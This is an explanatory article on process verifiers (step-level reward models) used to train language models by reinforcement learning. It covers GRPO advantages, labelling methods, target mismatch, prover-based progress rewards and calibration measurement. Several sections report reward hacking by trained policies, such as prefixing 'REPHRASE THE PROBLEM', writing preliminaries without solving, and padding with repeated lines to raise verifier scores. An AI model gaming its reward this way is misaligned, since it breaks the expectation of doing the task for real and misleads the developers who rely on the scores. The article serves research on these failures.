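# Process verifiers as training signals in reinforcement learning: calibration, mismatch with the task, and misleading updates

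## What a process verifier is and how its scores train a policy

A process verifier is a learned model that scores the intermediate steps of a solution, such as the lines of a mathematical argument or the actions a software agent takes toward a goal. Researchers also call these verifiers process reward models (PRMs) or step-level critics. Developers of large language models either use the scores to select the highest-scoring of several generated solutions, or turn them into a reward and train the language model by reinforcement learning, so that high-scoring steps become more frequent. Most experiments that train on these scores use mathematical problems and models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

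The usual alternative is an outcome check, which tests only the final result. It compares an answer with the known correct one or runs a program against unit tests.

### One wrong step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its labelling of steps with a problem that asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5, whose denominator is 7 less than three times the numerator. The answer is 14. Suppose a language model produces the four steps below (the solution and scores are invented).

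| Step | Text | Process verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x. The denominator is 3x − 7. | 0.98 |
| 2 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7). | 0.96 |
| 3 | Expanding the bracket, 5x = 6x − 7. | 0.07 |
| 4 | So x = 7. | 0.05 |

The solution should double the 7 at step 3 but doesn't. An outcome check compares 7 with 14 and returns 0 for the whole solution. The verifier's scores fall at step 3, which locates the mistake and leaves steps 1 and 2 with the credit they deserve. Step 4 follows from step 3, but it scores low because of a labelling convention. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had annotators mark the first major mistake in a solution, then labelled that step and every later one incorrect.

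If the last line instead read "So x = 14", the algebra would still be wrong, but the outcome check would return 1. Uesato and colleagues measured the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. The share was 12.4% for a model that started with five worked examples in its prompt and was trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. Training against a learned reward model instead reduced it to 5.5%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the human raters disagreed (2.1 to 22.8% for the first model, 2.6 to 8.4% for the second).

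Outcome checks can also reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), notes that "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a program that compares strings may reject one of them.

### From a score to an update

In reinforcement learning the model in training is called the policy, because it amounts to a rule that gives probabilities to possible next steps. Write π(a | s) for the probability of step a in state s, where the state consists of the problem and all the steps so far. Each step can earn a reward r, which is just a number. The return from step t onward is the sum of the rewards still to come:

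Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

Many methods use a discount factor to give later rewards less weight. A process verifier can give each step its own reward, whereas an outcome check leaves every reward except the last at zero.

A return of 0.6 means little by itself. It is good news on a problem where the policy averages 0.2 and bad news where it averages 0.9. Training methods therefore subtract a baseline b, an estimate of what the policy would have got anyway, and call the difference the advantage: Aₜ = Gₜ − b. The policy-gradient update then moves the model's parameters in the direction

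∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the expected return and E is an average over sampled solutions. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change of parameters that makes step aₜ more likely. The advantage scales this change, and a negative advantage reverses it, making the step less likely. Subtracting the baseline b reduces noise in the update without biasing its average, provided that b does not depend on the step taken. The average is unbiased because the probabilities of all possible steps sum to 1, so the sum of π ∇ log π over those steps is ∇1 = 0, and b multiplies that zero.

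Older methods train a second network to supply the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) avoids this by sampling several solutions to the same problem and comparing them with one another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the formula for the advantage of solution i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

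Suppose one of four solutions to the fraction problem reaches 14, so the outcome rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the correct solution and 0.0625 for each wrong one. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. The correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct solution would get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four succeed or all four fail, every deviation is zero and the group provides no training signal.

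If the solution in the table is one of the three failures, all four of its steps receive −0.58, including the two that were right. *VeriGate* (2026) cites this uniform treatment as a reason for step-level scores. These scores can also help when every attempt in a group fails. An outcome check gives four failed attempts at a hard problem the same score, while a process verifier can still distinguish an attempt that went wrong on the last line from one that made no progress.

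The same arithmetic applies to a verifier's scores. Suppose the verifier gives the four solutions overall scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first solution is correct. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.274, and the advantages are +1.46, +0.37, −0.73 and −1.10. The update makes the second solution more likely even though it is wrong, because its score is above the group's average.

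GRPO also limits the size of each update. It clips the ratio between a solution's new and old probability, so that one batch cannot move the policy too far, and it subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, on 16 solutions to each of 32 problems per step, and replacing the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. Because the reference moves with the policy, the penalty slows the policy's drift but does not keep its solutions similar to those on which the verifier was last tested.

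### Choosing a solution is easier than supplying the reward

Most evidence that a process verifier works comes from best-of-N selection. For each problem, the experimenter draws N solutions from a fixed model, scores them all with the verifier, and checks whether the top-scoring one is correct. The verifier only has to rank the kind of solution this model already produces, and a bad ranking affects the result on only one problem.

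A verifier's mistakes matter more in training than in best-of-n selection because training compounds them. Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains a phrase that earns a score of 1 regardless of the mathematics, while every other solution scores 0.5. Best-of-100 selection will encounter the phrase on about one problem in a hundred, so the overall results will barely change. In an idealised training method, where each update multiplies the odds of a solution by exp(0.05 × score), the phrase gains about 2.5% in odds with every update and appears in half of all solutions after roughly 370 updates. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. This can happen even if the policy has no concept of a verifier, because the update rule makes higher-scoring solutions more likely.

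Training cannot reinforce a verifier error that the policy never triggers. Gupta and Joshi therefore call a false positive "exploitable" only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. But they also note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used the same verifier to select solutions and to train a policy. The verifier was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human step labels. They first used it to pick the best of 1,024 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Its picks had an accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single attempt. But when they used the sum of its step scores as the reward, which is the standard method, training collapsed almost immediately.

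The comparison is not quite clean, because selection weighted each solution's score towards its worst step and the failed training run did not. When training used the same weighting, the verifier alone matched runs with outcome rewards in about 30% as many training steps. The same verifier, with the same selection score, therefore produced a collapse in one run and a success in another. Some of the difference came from how each run combined the step scores, which a best-of-N result tests only if the training reward combines them the same way.

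### Early results and present practice

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and final-answer feedback in 2022, using grade-school word problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained their process verifier on only 1,560 annotated solutions. They then trained the model by expert iteration, which is closer to repeated selection than to the policy gradient above. At each step of a solution, the model generated 96 candidates, and the one the verifier scored highest was kept and continued. The model was then fine-tuned on the finished solutions, and the process was repeated for up to five rounds. Final-answer error fell from 14.1% with selection alone to 12.9% with selection and training. A reward model trained only on final answers did just as well, at 12.7%. The share of correct answers whose solutions contained a wrong step barely changed,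 from 3.5% to 3.8%. Training with the process verifier helped slightly, and there was no obvious sign that the model exploited it, but five rounds of imitation give a model much less opportunity to do so than thousands of policy-gradient updates.

Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved to the harder MATH problems and collected far more human judgements, with 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Their best process verifier, choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, got 78.2% of 500 test problems right. It beat an outcome-trained verifier at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number rose, which is some evidence that it stayed reliable in a fairly wide search. However, the verifier only chose among solutions from a fixed model. They deliberately left out reinforcement learning and called it a natural next step.

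DeepSeek took that step and backed away from it. The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero used only rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct format, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its "unsuccessful attempts" and gives these reasons:

- In general reasoning it is hard to say what counts as one step.
- It is hard to determine whether a given step is correct. Automatic labelling may be too poor, and manual labelling does not scale.
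- A learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the policy raises its reward without getting better at the task, and retraining the verifier to keep up costs computation and complicates the whole process.

The report acknowledges that process reward models are good at reranking finished solutions and guiding a search, and that its own failure does not prove the approach unworkable. It gives no figures for the failed attempt, so readers can't tell how close it came. "Inevitably" looks too strong after the worst-step runs of Cheng and colleagues. But those runs used models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence of what would happen at DeepSeek's scale. They also produced some reward hacking, which outcome rewards on a tenth of the data helped to reduce.

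Practice since then has mostly followed DeepSeek. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model against outcome checks. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it the newest of the three main kinds of post-training, after instruction tuning and training on human preferences. Gupta and Joshi find that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR, which was popularised alongside GRPO. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, find the same ingredients in the public reports on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K1.5, Qwen3 and several others. They treat the choice between outcome-only training and explicit process reward models as still disputed.

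*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step verifier brings back the gameability that outcome checks had removed. This is part of the paper's case for its alternative, Program Learning, which checks steps with ordinary code. But the argument holds even without that alternative, because the process verifier is a model and the policy can learn to exploit its errors. The reason to accept this risk is that a single 0 or 1 at the end of a very long solution gives the policy little to learn from.

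### Where the trouble comes from

A designer who trains on step scores wants task success, here a policy that solves problems. The scores can lead elsewhere for three reasons.

One is target mismatch, in which the quantity the verifier predicts differs from task success. Suppose a verifier judges the correctness of each step perfectly. "Call the numerator x", "x is a number" and "the denominator depends on x" are all correct, so a policy could collect perfect scores for steps like these without ever reaching 14. Cheng and colleagues saw something similar with summed scores, when their models learned to write the preliminary thinking and leave out the solution. More accurate predictions would not have fixed this, because the verifier was predicting the wrong quantity.

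Prediction error is the more familiar problem. The verifier gives 0.8 to "5x = 6x − 7", a step that is wrong under its own target. Some of this error comes from the training labels; Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in the OpenAI collection are mistaken. The damage depends on which solutions the error affects, since GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which cancels an error that raises every score equally but not one that raises a single solution's score.

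A verifier can also become less accurate when the policy or the task changes. It is trained on solutions a model wrote at one point, but reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions grew much longer during training, and the word "wait" became common in them as the model went back over earlier lines. A verifier trained on short, tidy solutions has no good basis for scoring "Wait, the 7 should be doubled", which corrects a mistake the verifier has already marked down. Uesato and colleagues found in preliminary tests that retraining the reward model between rounds made no significant difference for their fine-tuned models, so a verifier does not always become outdated quickly. But it can over longer runs. Gupta and Joshi report that a fixed process reward model loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds.

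## Choosing what the verifier should estimate and how to label it

A verifier's score of 0.8 can mean that a step is probably correct, or that the policy will probably reach the right answer from that step. The training labels determine which one the verifier learns to predict, so designers can choose a target without noticing.

### Four meanings of a score

Most process verifiers estimate one of four quantities. As before, s is the problem and the steps so far, and a is the next step.

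- Step correctness is 1 if the step is true and follows from the lines before it, and 0 if not.
- Success probability, written Qπ(s, a), is the chance that the policy π reaches the correct final answer if it takes step a and then finishes the solution itself.
- Progress is the change that the step makes to this chance: Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s). Here Vπ(s) is the chance of success before the step, averaged over the steps the policy might take.
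- Agreement with a judge is the mark that a person or another language model would give the step under a written rubric.

The table applies all four to possible steps in the fraction problem, with invented numbers. The policy solves the problem 40% of the time from the start, and 70% of the time once it has written a correct equation. The rubric measures whether a step is clear and explained.

| Step | Correctness | Success probability | Progress | Judge |
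|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement: "We want the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5." | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong step, later corrected: "Expanding the bracket, 5x = 6x − 7." | 0 | 0.25 | −0.45 | 0.8 |
| Insight: "The numerator is 2k and the denominator is 5k." | 1 | 0.85 | +0.45 | 0.5 |

After the wrong step, the policy still recovers a quarter of the time by writing something like "Wait, the 7 should be doubled". That correction would raise the chance of success from 0.25 to perhaps 0.90, so its progress reward would be +0.65.

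Labeling steps by correctness gives the restatement and the insight the same score, so the policy gains nothing by looking for the insight. Correctness labels can also be too strict. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer. Penalizing each of these steps would discourage the search.

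Success probability has a different fault. It credits a step for the position the step started from. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 outranks one that raises it by 0.20, because success was already more likely before the first step. When they rewarded a policy with success probabilities in training, it learned to open its answers with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and failed to find the better strategy of solving the problem. The probabilities were those of a strong model that could solve the problem with or without that line, so the line scored well even though it contributed nothing.

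Progress gives such a line a score of zero. But it measures how much a step helps one policy reach the final answer, which may not be what the designer intended to measure. For a policy that is bad at algebra and good at trial and error, "Try 10, then 12, then 14" could count as more progress than a correct equation. A false step that happens to lead to the correct answer, 14, also counts as progress.

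Under the invented rubric, the wrong step scores higher than the insight because it comes with an explanation. That would be a careless rubric for mathematics, but in medicine or safety there is often no program that can check the answer, so training has to rely on somebody's judgement. Li and colleagues warn that a hidden prompt, or simply the choice of judge, can then produce an apparent gain that reflects only a preference peculiar to that judge.

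All of these faults are target mismatch: a verifier that reproduced its column of the table exactly would have them in full.

### Where the labels come from

Human annotators can mark the correctness of each step directly. The main collection is PRM800K, the step labels from Lightman and colleagues. Marking by hand is slow and expensive, but annotators can save effort by stopping at the first wrong step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) credits Lightman and colleagues with showing that labels up to that step are enough to train a verifier. However, these labels contain no examples of recovery from a mistake, which is a drawback for policies that check their own work.

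The common automatic method for labeling steps uses Monte Carlo rollouts. Math-Shepherd, a dataset of about 440,000 solutions to school and competition problems, is the standard example. A language model called the completer takes the problem and the first few steps, then finishes the solution k times independently. A program compares each final answer with the known one. The share of successes is a soft label that estimates the completer's probability of success from those steps. A hard label reduces that share to good or bad, often by counting the steps so far as good if any rollout succeeds.

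This rule changes what the verifier estimates. Suppose the completer succeeds from some point 10% of the time. Eight rollouts all fail with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, so the rule marks the point good 57% of the time. At a true success rate of 30% it does so 94% of the time, and at 50% almost always. A verifier trained on enough of these labels will learn to output 0.57 where the completer's success rate is 0.10. Its score is the success probability of a policy that makes eight attempts and keeps a correct one if it finds any. Training counts single attempts, so the verifier is optimistic (its scores are too high on average), even though it predicts its own labels perfectly.

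The rule makes more sense if the verifier is meant to estimate whether a step is correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), which introduced the OmegaPRM labelling method, argues that one successful rollout shows the steps so far to be logically sound, leaving aside false positives. A stricter rule would also mislabel sound steps on hard problems. If it required four successes in eight rollouts, it would label a sound step with a 10% success rate as bad more than 99% of the time.

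Labeling a step by whether a completer reaches the right answer from it produces many false positives, because the completer can succeed from a wrong step by luck or by correcting the mistake. It can also produce false negatives, because the completer can fail from a right step when the rest of the problem is hard. False positives are more likely on easy problems or with a strong completer, and false negatives on hard problems or with a weak one. Adding rollouts does not remove either kind of error.

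More rollouts reduce sampling error. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*, point out that k rollouts can produce only k + 1 different labels, and that the noise is greatest at success rates near 0.5. The standard deviation of a soft label is √(p(1 − p)/k), where p is the true success rate. With eight rollouts, this is 0.18 at p = 0.5 and 0.11 at p = 0.1. The noise in soft labels cancels over many examples, so it does not shift the target on average. Progress labels are noisier because each is the difference between two estimates. With eight rollouts on each side of a step and p near 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.25, which is larger than the effect of most single steps.

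Rollouts also take a lot of compute. Labelling a 16-step solution with eight rollouts per step takes 128 completions. OmegaPRM uses a binary search instead, which needs only four tests, or 32 completions. It tests the middle of the solution, discards the half that cannot contain the first error, and repeats. The search relies on later points in a solution also failing once it has gone wrong, which is not true of a policy that corrects itself.

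*AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) labels steps without rollouts. It trains a verifier on final answers only, uses it to score every partial solution, and computes the relative change in score from one step to the next. If the score falls by more than half, it labels that step and all later ones wrong. On a benchmark of arithmetic slips in grade-school problems, this rule had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.90, but slips where the two sides of an equation differ are among the easiest errors to notice. The labels take little compute and are close to measuring progress, but they inherit the first verifier's mistakes.

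The remaining source of step labels is a model judge, a large language model that reads the solution and marks each step right or wrong. *SCAN* (2025) observes that this transfers the large model's ability to detect errors to a smaller verifier. The smaller verifier also learns to miss the errors that the judge misses. These methods can be combined. For example, *StepWiser* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train its judge on step labels derived from checked final answers.

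### A comparison of labels

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the three sources directly. Alibaba's Qwen team trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. They tested how well each verifier picked the best of eight solutions, averaging the results over seven mathematics benchmarks. They also used ProcessBench, where a verifier has to find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, so a verifier cannot do well by flagging everything or nothing.

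| Labels | Training solutions | Best of eight (%) | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, the team's own | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels were far better for finding errors, even though their dataset was the smallest. At selection, the verifiers differed by less than two points, and a simple majority vote beat them all with 66.2%. The paper describes human labels as the worst at selection, but Math-Shepherd scored lower in its reported figures.

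Most rows of the table differ in more than their labels because the datasets contain different problems and solutions. The cleanest comparison is between the team's own rollouts and the model judge, because both labelled the same 860,000 solutions. The verifier trained on rollout labels did better on grade-school problems (74.0 against 60.9) but much worse on olympiad problems (19.4 against 39.4). It wrongly reported a mistake in 59% of error-free olympiad solutions, compared with 3% for the judge-trained verifier. This would be expected if rollouts from sound steps often fail on hard problems. The Math-Shepherd verifier had the opposite problem, accepting 94% of the error-free olympiad solutions but locating only 7% of the errors in the flawed ones.

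A verifier that is worse at finding errors can be better at choosing solutions when the selection test checks only answers, because it loses fewer points for marking down solutions that reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had people read solutions with correct answers and found that many contained faulty reasoning, especially on harder problems. On ProcessBench cases of this kind, the verifier trained on human labels caught the error 38% of the time, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd caught it 4% of the time.

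The team got its best results by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. Training on this smaller set gave roughly the same ProcessBench score as training on the full set with the judge's labels. In a larger run with filtered data, hard labels clearly beat soft ones, and requiring more than one successful rollout to label a step good made the verifier worse on both tests. The final 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% at selection.

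These results favour human and judge labels for estimating step correctness. They are weaker evidence about estimating success probability, because ProcessBench tests for step correctness and penalises a verifier that correctly predicts a recovery from a wrong step. Hard labels may have done better for the same reason, since the team attributes their advantage to soft labels giving sound steps scores below 1. None of these verifiers was used to train a policy.

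The labels affect how the scores should be combined. With rollout labels, the last step's score alone worked best for selection, while the product or minimum of all the scores worked better with human or judge labels. A score trained on rollout labels estimates the chance of future success, which already takes the whole solution so far into account. Multiplying these scores therefore counts the same doubt repeatedly, so four scores of 0.5 give a product of about 0.06.

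### Progress under another policy

By 2024, automatically labelled process rewards had improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2% over outcome rewards. Setlur and colleagues, at Google and Carnegie Mellon University, thought the target was at fault. They proposed to measure progress under a second policy, which they called the prover, and trained verifiers to predict it. They named these process advantage verifiers. In training, each step a receives

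Qπ(s, a) + α Aμ(s, a)

The first term represents the final result of the policy π being trained. The second is the change in the success probability of the prover μ, weighted by α.

Using the policy itself as the prover adds little. With μ = π, the expression equals Vπ(s) + (1 + α) Aπ(s, a). Vπ(s) is the same for every step the policy could take in state s, so it drops out of the average update, as a baseline does. On average, the update is therefore the outcome-only update multiplied by 1 + α, and a higher learning rate would have the same effect. Estimating the policy's own progress at each step could still make individual updates less noisy, and Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a policy this way at about the same time, using fresh rollouts.

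A different prover helps only if its success rates distinguish the policy's good steps from its bad ones. Setlur and colleagues build provers from the policy by letting it make K attempts and counting a success if any attempt is correct. If the policy succeeds from a step with probability Qπ, the prover succeeds with probability Qμ = 1 − (1 − Qπ)ᴷ. For two steps from which the policy succeeds 5% and 15% of the time, the prover's success probabilities are 1 − 0.95ᴷ and 1 − 0.85ᴷ.

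| Prover | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Best of 32 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Best of 100 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.006 |

The best-of-100 prover succeeds from any point in a solution and a very weak prover fails from any point, so neither prover's success rate shows which steps matter. The right strength also depends on the problem. If the policy's own success rates from two points in a solution are 0.5 and 0.7, using best-of-4 as the prover shrinks the difference from 0.20 to 0.05.

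The prover must also roughly agree with the policy about which steps are good. A prover that is very good at geometry might reward a geometric construction that the policy can never finish. The paper's theorem combines the two conditions by showing that, for a small update, the policy's improvement is at least proportional to the sum of the variance of Aμ across the policy's possible steps and the average of Aμ × Aπ. The first term is large when the prover distinguishes between the steps, and the second is negative when the prover and policy disagree. The proof assumes exact values for every possible step, which no trained verifier provides.

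The same pattern appeared in a toy task with no verifier error. A small network had to produce a sequence containing a hidden string of five symbols, and the experimenters could vary the prover's strength and compute its progress almost exactly. With a well-chosen prover, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations. Provers that were too weak or too strong gave progress values near zero and no such benefit.

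For real training, the team used Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on the MATH problems. It estimated the success rates of over 300,000 partial solutions, using 20 rollouts for each, and fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model to predict those rates. Progress is the difference between two successive predictions. Policies trained with the combined reward were more than 7 percentage points more accurate than policies trained on outcomes alone (the abstract says more than 6), and matched their accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. They also kept more variety. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the outcome-trained 2-billion-parameter policy solved fewer problems than the model had before reinforcement learning, while the policy trained on progress did not.

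The best prover for both policy sizes was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. Both policies overtook it within a few updates, but the fixed verifier kept helping them, which suggests that they were not just learning to imitate a better model.

These 2024 results come from one team, on small models whose solutions were limited to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Reasoning models now write far more and revise as they go. DeepSeek reported its failure with process reward models in 2025, and Li and colleagues still treated the question as open in 2026. The gains are good evidence that the choice of target matters, but they don't show how much of the benefit would remain at a much larger scale.

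### Tying the scores to the final answer

Setlur and colleagues still checked final answers during training. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tried to do without the check by building the outcome into the step scores themselves. Their method, conditional reward modelling, treats a solution as a series of chances to go irretrievably wrong. The verifier predicts h(t), the probability that the correct answer becomes unreachable at step t, given that it was still reachable before. The probability of surviving all T steps is

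S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). The rewards therefore add up to log S(T), the logarithm of the predicted chance that the answer is right. The paper derives this reward from potential-based shaping, a way of adding step rewards without changing which policy is best.

Suppose a verifier gives four steps h values of 0.02, 0.02, 0.90 and 0.10. The rewards are −0.02, −0.02, −2.30 and −0.11, and S(T) is 0.086. The third step receives almost all of the penalty. No reward can be above zero, so a policy cannot raise its total by adding true but useless lines. It might still get a higher total by stopping early, unless the verifier gives a high h to a final step that contains no correct answer.

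The training data came from Math-Shepherd. For a solution with a correct answer, training raises S(T). For a wrong one, it lowers S(T) and raises the predicted probability that the failure began at the labelled step. Accuracy in selecting from 128 solutions rose from 38.2% without any step labels to 47.6% with a tenth of them and 56.6% with all of them. Linking the scores to the outcome was not enough on its own for the verifier to identify the step where the failure began.

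Zhang, Shan and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with no outcome checks. It reached 77.8% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary process reward model trained on the same data and 76.0% for the worst-step method of Cheng and colleagues. Under the ordinary model, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the policy filled its answers with repeated lines. On the AIME 2024 competition, the new method scored 43.3% against 26.6% for the worst-step method, a difference of only five problems out of 30. With outcome checks added, the MATH score rose to 80.4% but the AIME score fell to 33.3%, so the AIME results are too noisy to be strong evidence.

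Conditional reward modelling keeps some target mismatch. A solution that reaches the correct answer, 14, through bad algebra counts as never having gone wrong, so training teaches the verifier to accept all its steps. A policy that samples its next step also nearly always has some chance of recovering from a mistake, so the correct answer is rarely unreachable. In practice, the labels record that a particular completer failed to reach it in a limited number of attempts.

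### Which target to train on

The case for estimating step correctness is strongest when sound reasoning is part of what the designer wants, as in a proof that people will read. Correctness labels also stay valid when the policy changes. "5x = 6x − 7" is a wrong expansion whichever policy writes it, whereas a success probability of 0.25 describes one policy at one time. But correct steps that make no progress score as well as a correct solution, so a reward for correctness needs an outcome check or some other reward for finishing.

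Success probability suits selection and search, which involve choosing which partial solution to continue. Used as a training signal, it rewards the policy for being in a favourable position, even if the latest step made no progress. The policy that learned to rephrase its problems shows this risk. A designer who already has a verifier that estimates success probability can instead train on the change in score from one step to the next, provided the scores are accurate enough for small differences to reflect real progress.

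Progress under a separate prover has the best results in online training and gives no reward for padding. If the prover is fixed, the correct value for a given step also stays the same as the policy improves, although the steps may become unfamiliar to the verifier. This method requires many rollouts and a search for a prover of suitable strength. The rollouts require known answers, so an outcome check on the same problems adds almost no work, and there is little reason to leave it out. Conditional reward modelling is more attractive when the answers available for labelling do not cover the problems used for training.

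When answers can't be checked, the designer can fall back on a judge's scores. The training data then has no independent measure of success, so the designer should set one up from the start and keep it out of training. It could be a second judge with a different prompt, or people who score a sample of the policy's work without seeing the first judge's scores.

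## Measuring and correcting the verifier's calibration

Rollouts can test a verifier that estimates success. Collect the partial solutions, or prefixes, that it scored 0.7, and let the policy finish each of them. If about 70% of the completions reach the right answer, the score of 0.7 is calibrated. A verifier is calibrated for a policy π if the same holds at every score p:

E[ qπ(s) | r(s) = p ] = p

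Here r(s) is the score of prefix s, and qπ(s) is the chance that policy π reaches the right answer from it. The definition must specify a policy because the chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. It requires scores to be right only on average. If half of the prefixes scored 0.7 have a true chance of 0.5 and the other half 0.9, the score is calibrated even though it is off by 0.2 for every prefix.

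### The Brier score and expected calibration error

Two numbers usually summarise calibration. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score rᵢ and the result yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ − yᵢ)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups prefixes with similar scores into bins, compares the average score in each bin with the share of successes there, and weights the gaps by the number of prefixes:

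ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |average score in bin b − success rate in bin b|

Suppose a verifier scores 100 prefixes, the policy finishes each one once, and the results fall into three bins.

| Score | Prefixes | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.15. Every score is above the corresponding success rate, so this verifier overestimates the chance of success. Its Brier score is 0.190.

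Replacing each score with the success rate of its bin brings the ECE down to zero. So does giving all 100 prefixes the same score of 0.39, the overall success rate, regardless of their content. They then all fall into one bin, where the average score and the success rate are both 0.39.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.190 |
| Corrected: 0.10, 0.35, 0.70 | 0 | 0.166 |
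| Constant: 0.39 | 0 | 0.238 |

The constant is useless for training with GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group. Only the Brier score shows this. It includes a penalty for miscalibration. Here the penalty is the weighted mean of the squared gaps, 0.0245, and it accounts for the whole difference between the first two rows. The rest of the Brier score depends on how well the verifier's scores separate prefixes that succeed from those that fail. That part rarely reaches zero, because a score of 0.35 can be right on average but never equals a result of 0 or 1.

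Sampling noise affects both measures. Even a perfectly calibrated verifier would show a typical gap of about 0.04 in a bin of 100 independent prefixes with a true success rate of 0.5. Prefixes from the same problem are not independent, so the real noise is larger.

### One verifier and six models

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest measurement of process verifiers' calibration. It tests whether a verifier's score can serve as the probability that a particular model will finish a solution correctly. The main verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the final model from the Qwen team's comparison of labels. Six small models wrote the solutions: two Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models, and one Llama and one Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of R1.

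The team had each model write eight solutions to a problem and then try eight times to finish the solution from every prefix. It used the share of correct attempts as the ground truth, an estimate of the true success probability. The problems were MATH500, the usual test set of 500 MATH problems, and the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The team then corrected the verifier separately for each model, using rollouts on 500 other problems from the MATH training set.

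| Model | MATH500 solved | ECE before | ECE after | AIME solved | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
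| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the original scores were fairly good on MATH500 and far too high on AIME. Overestimates accounted for 0.282 of the Brier score of 0.289 on AIME. The correction reduced the ECE slightly on MATH500 and by more than 70% on AIME.

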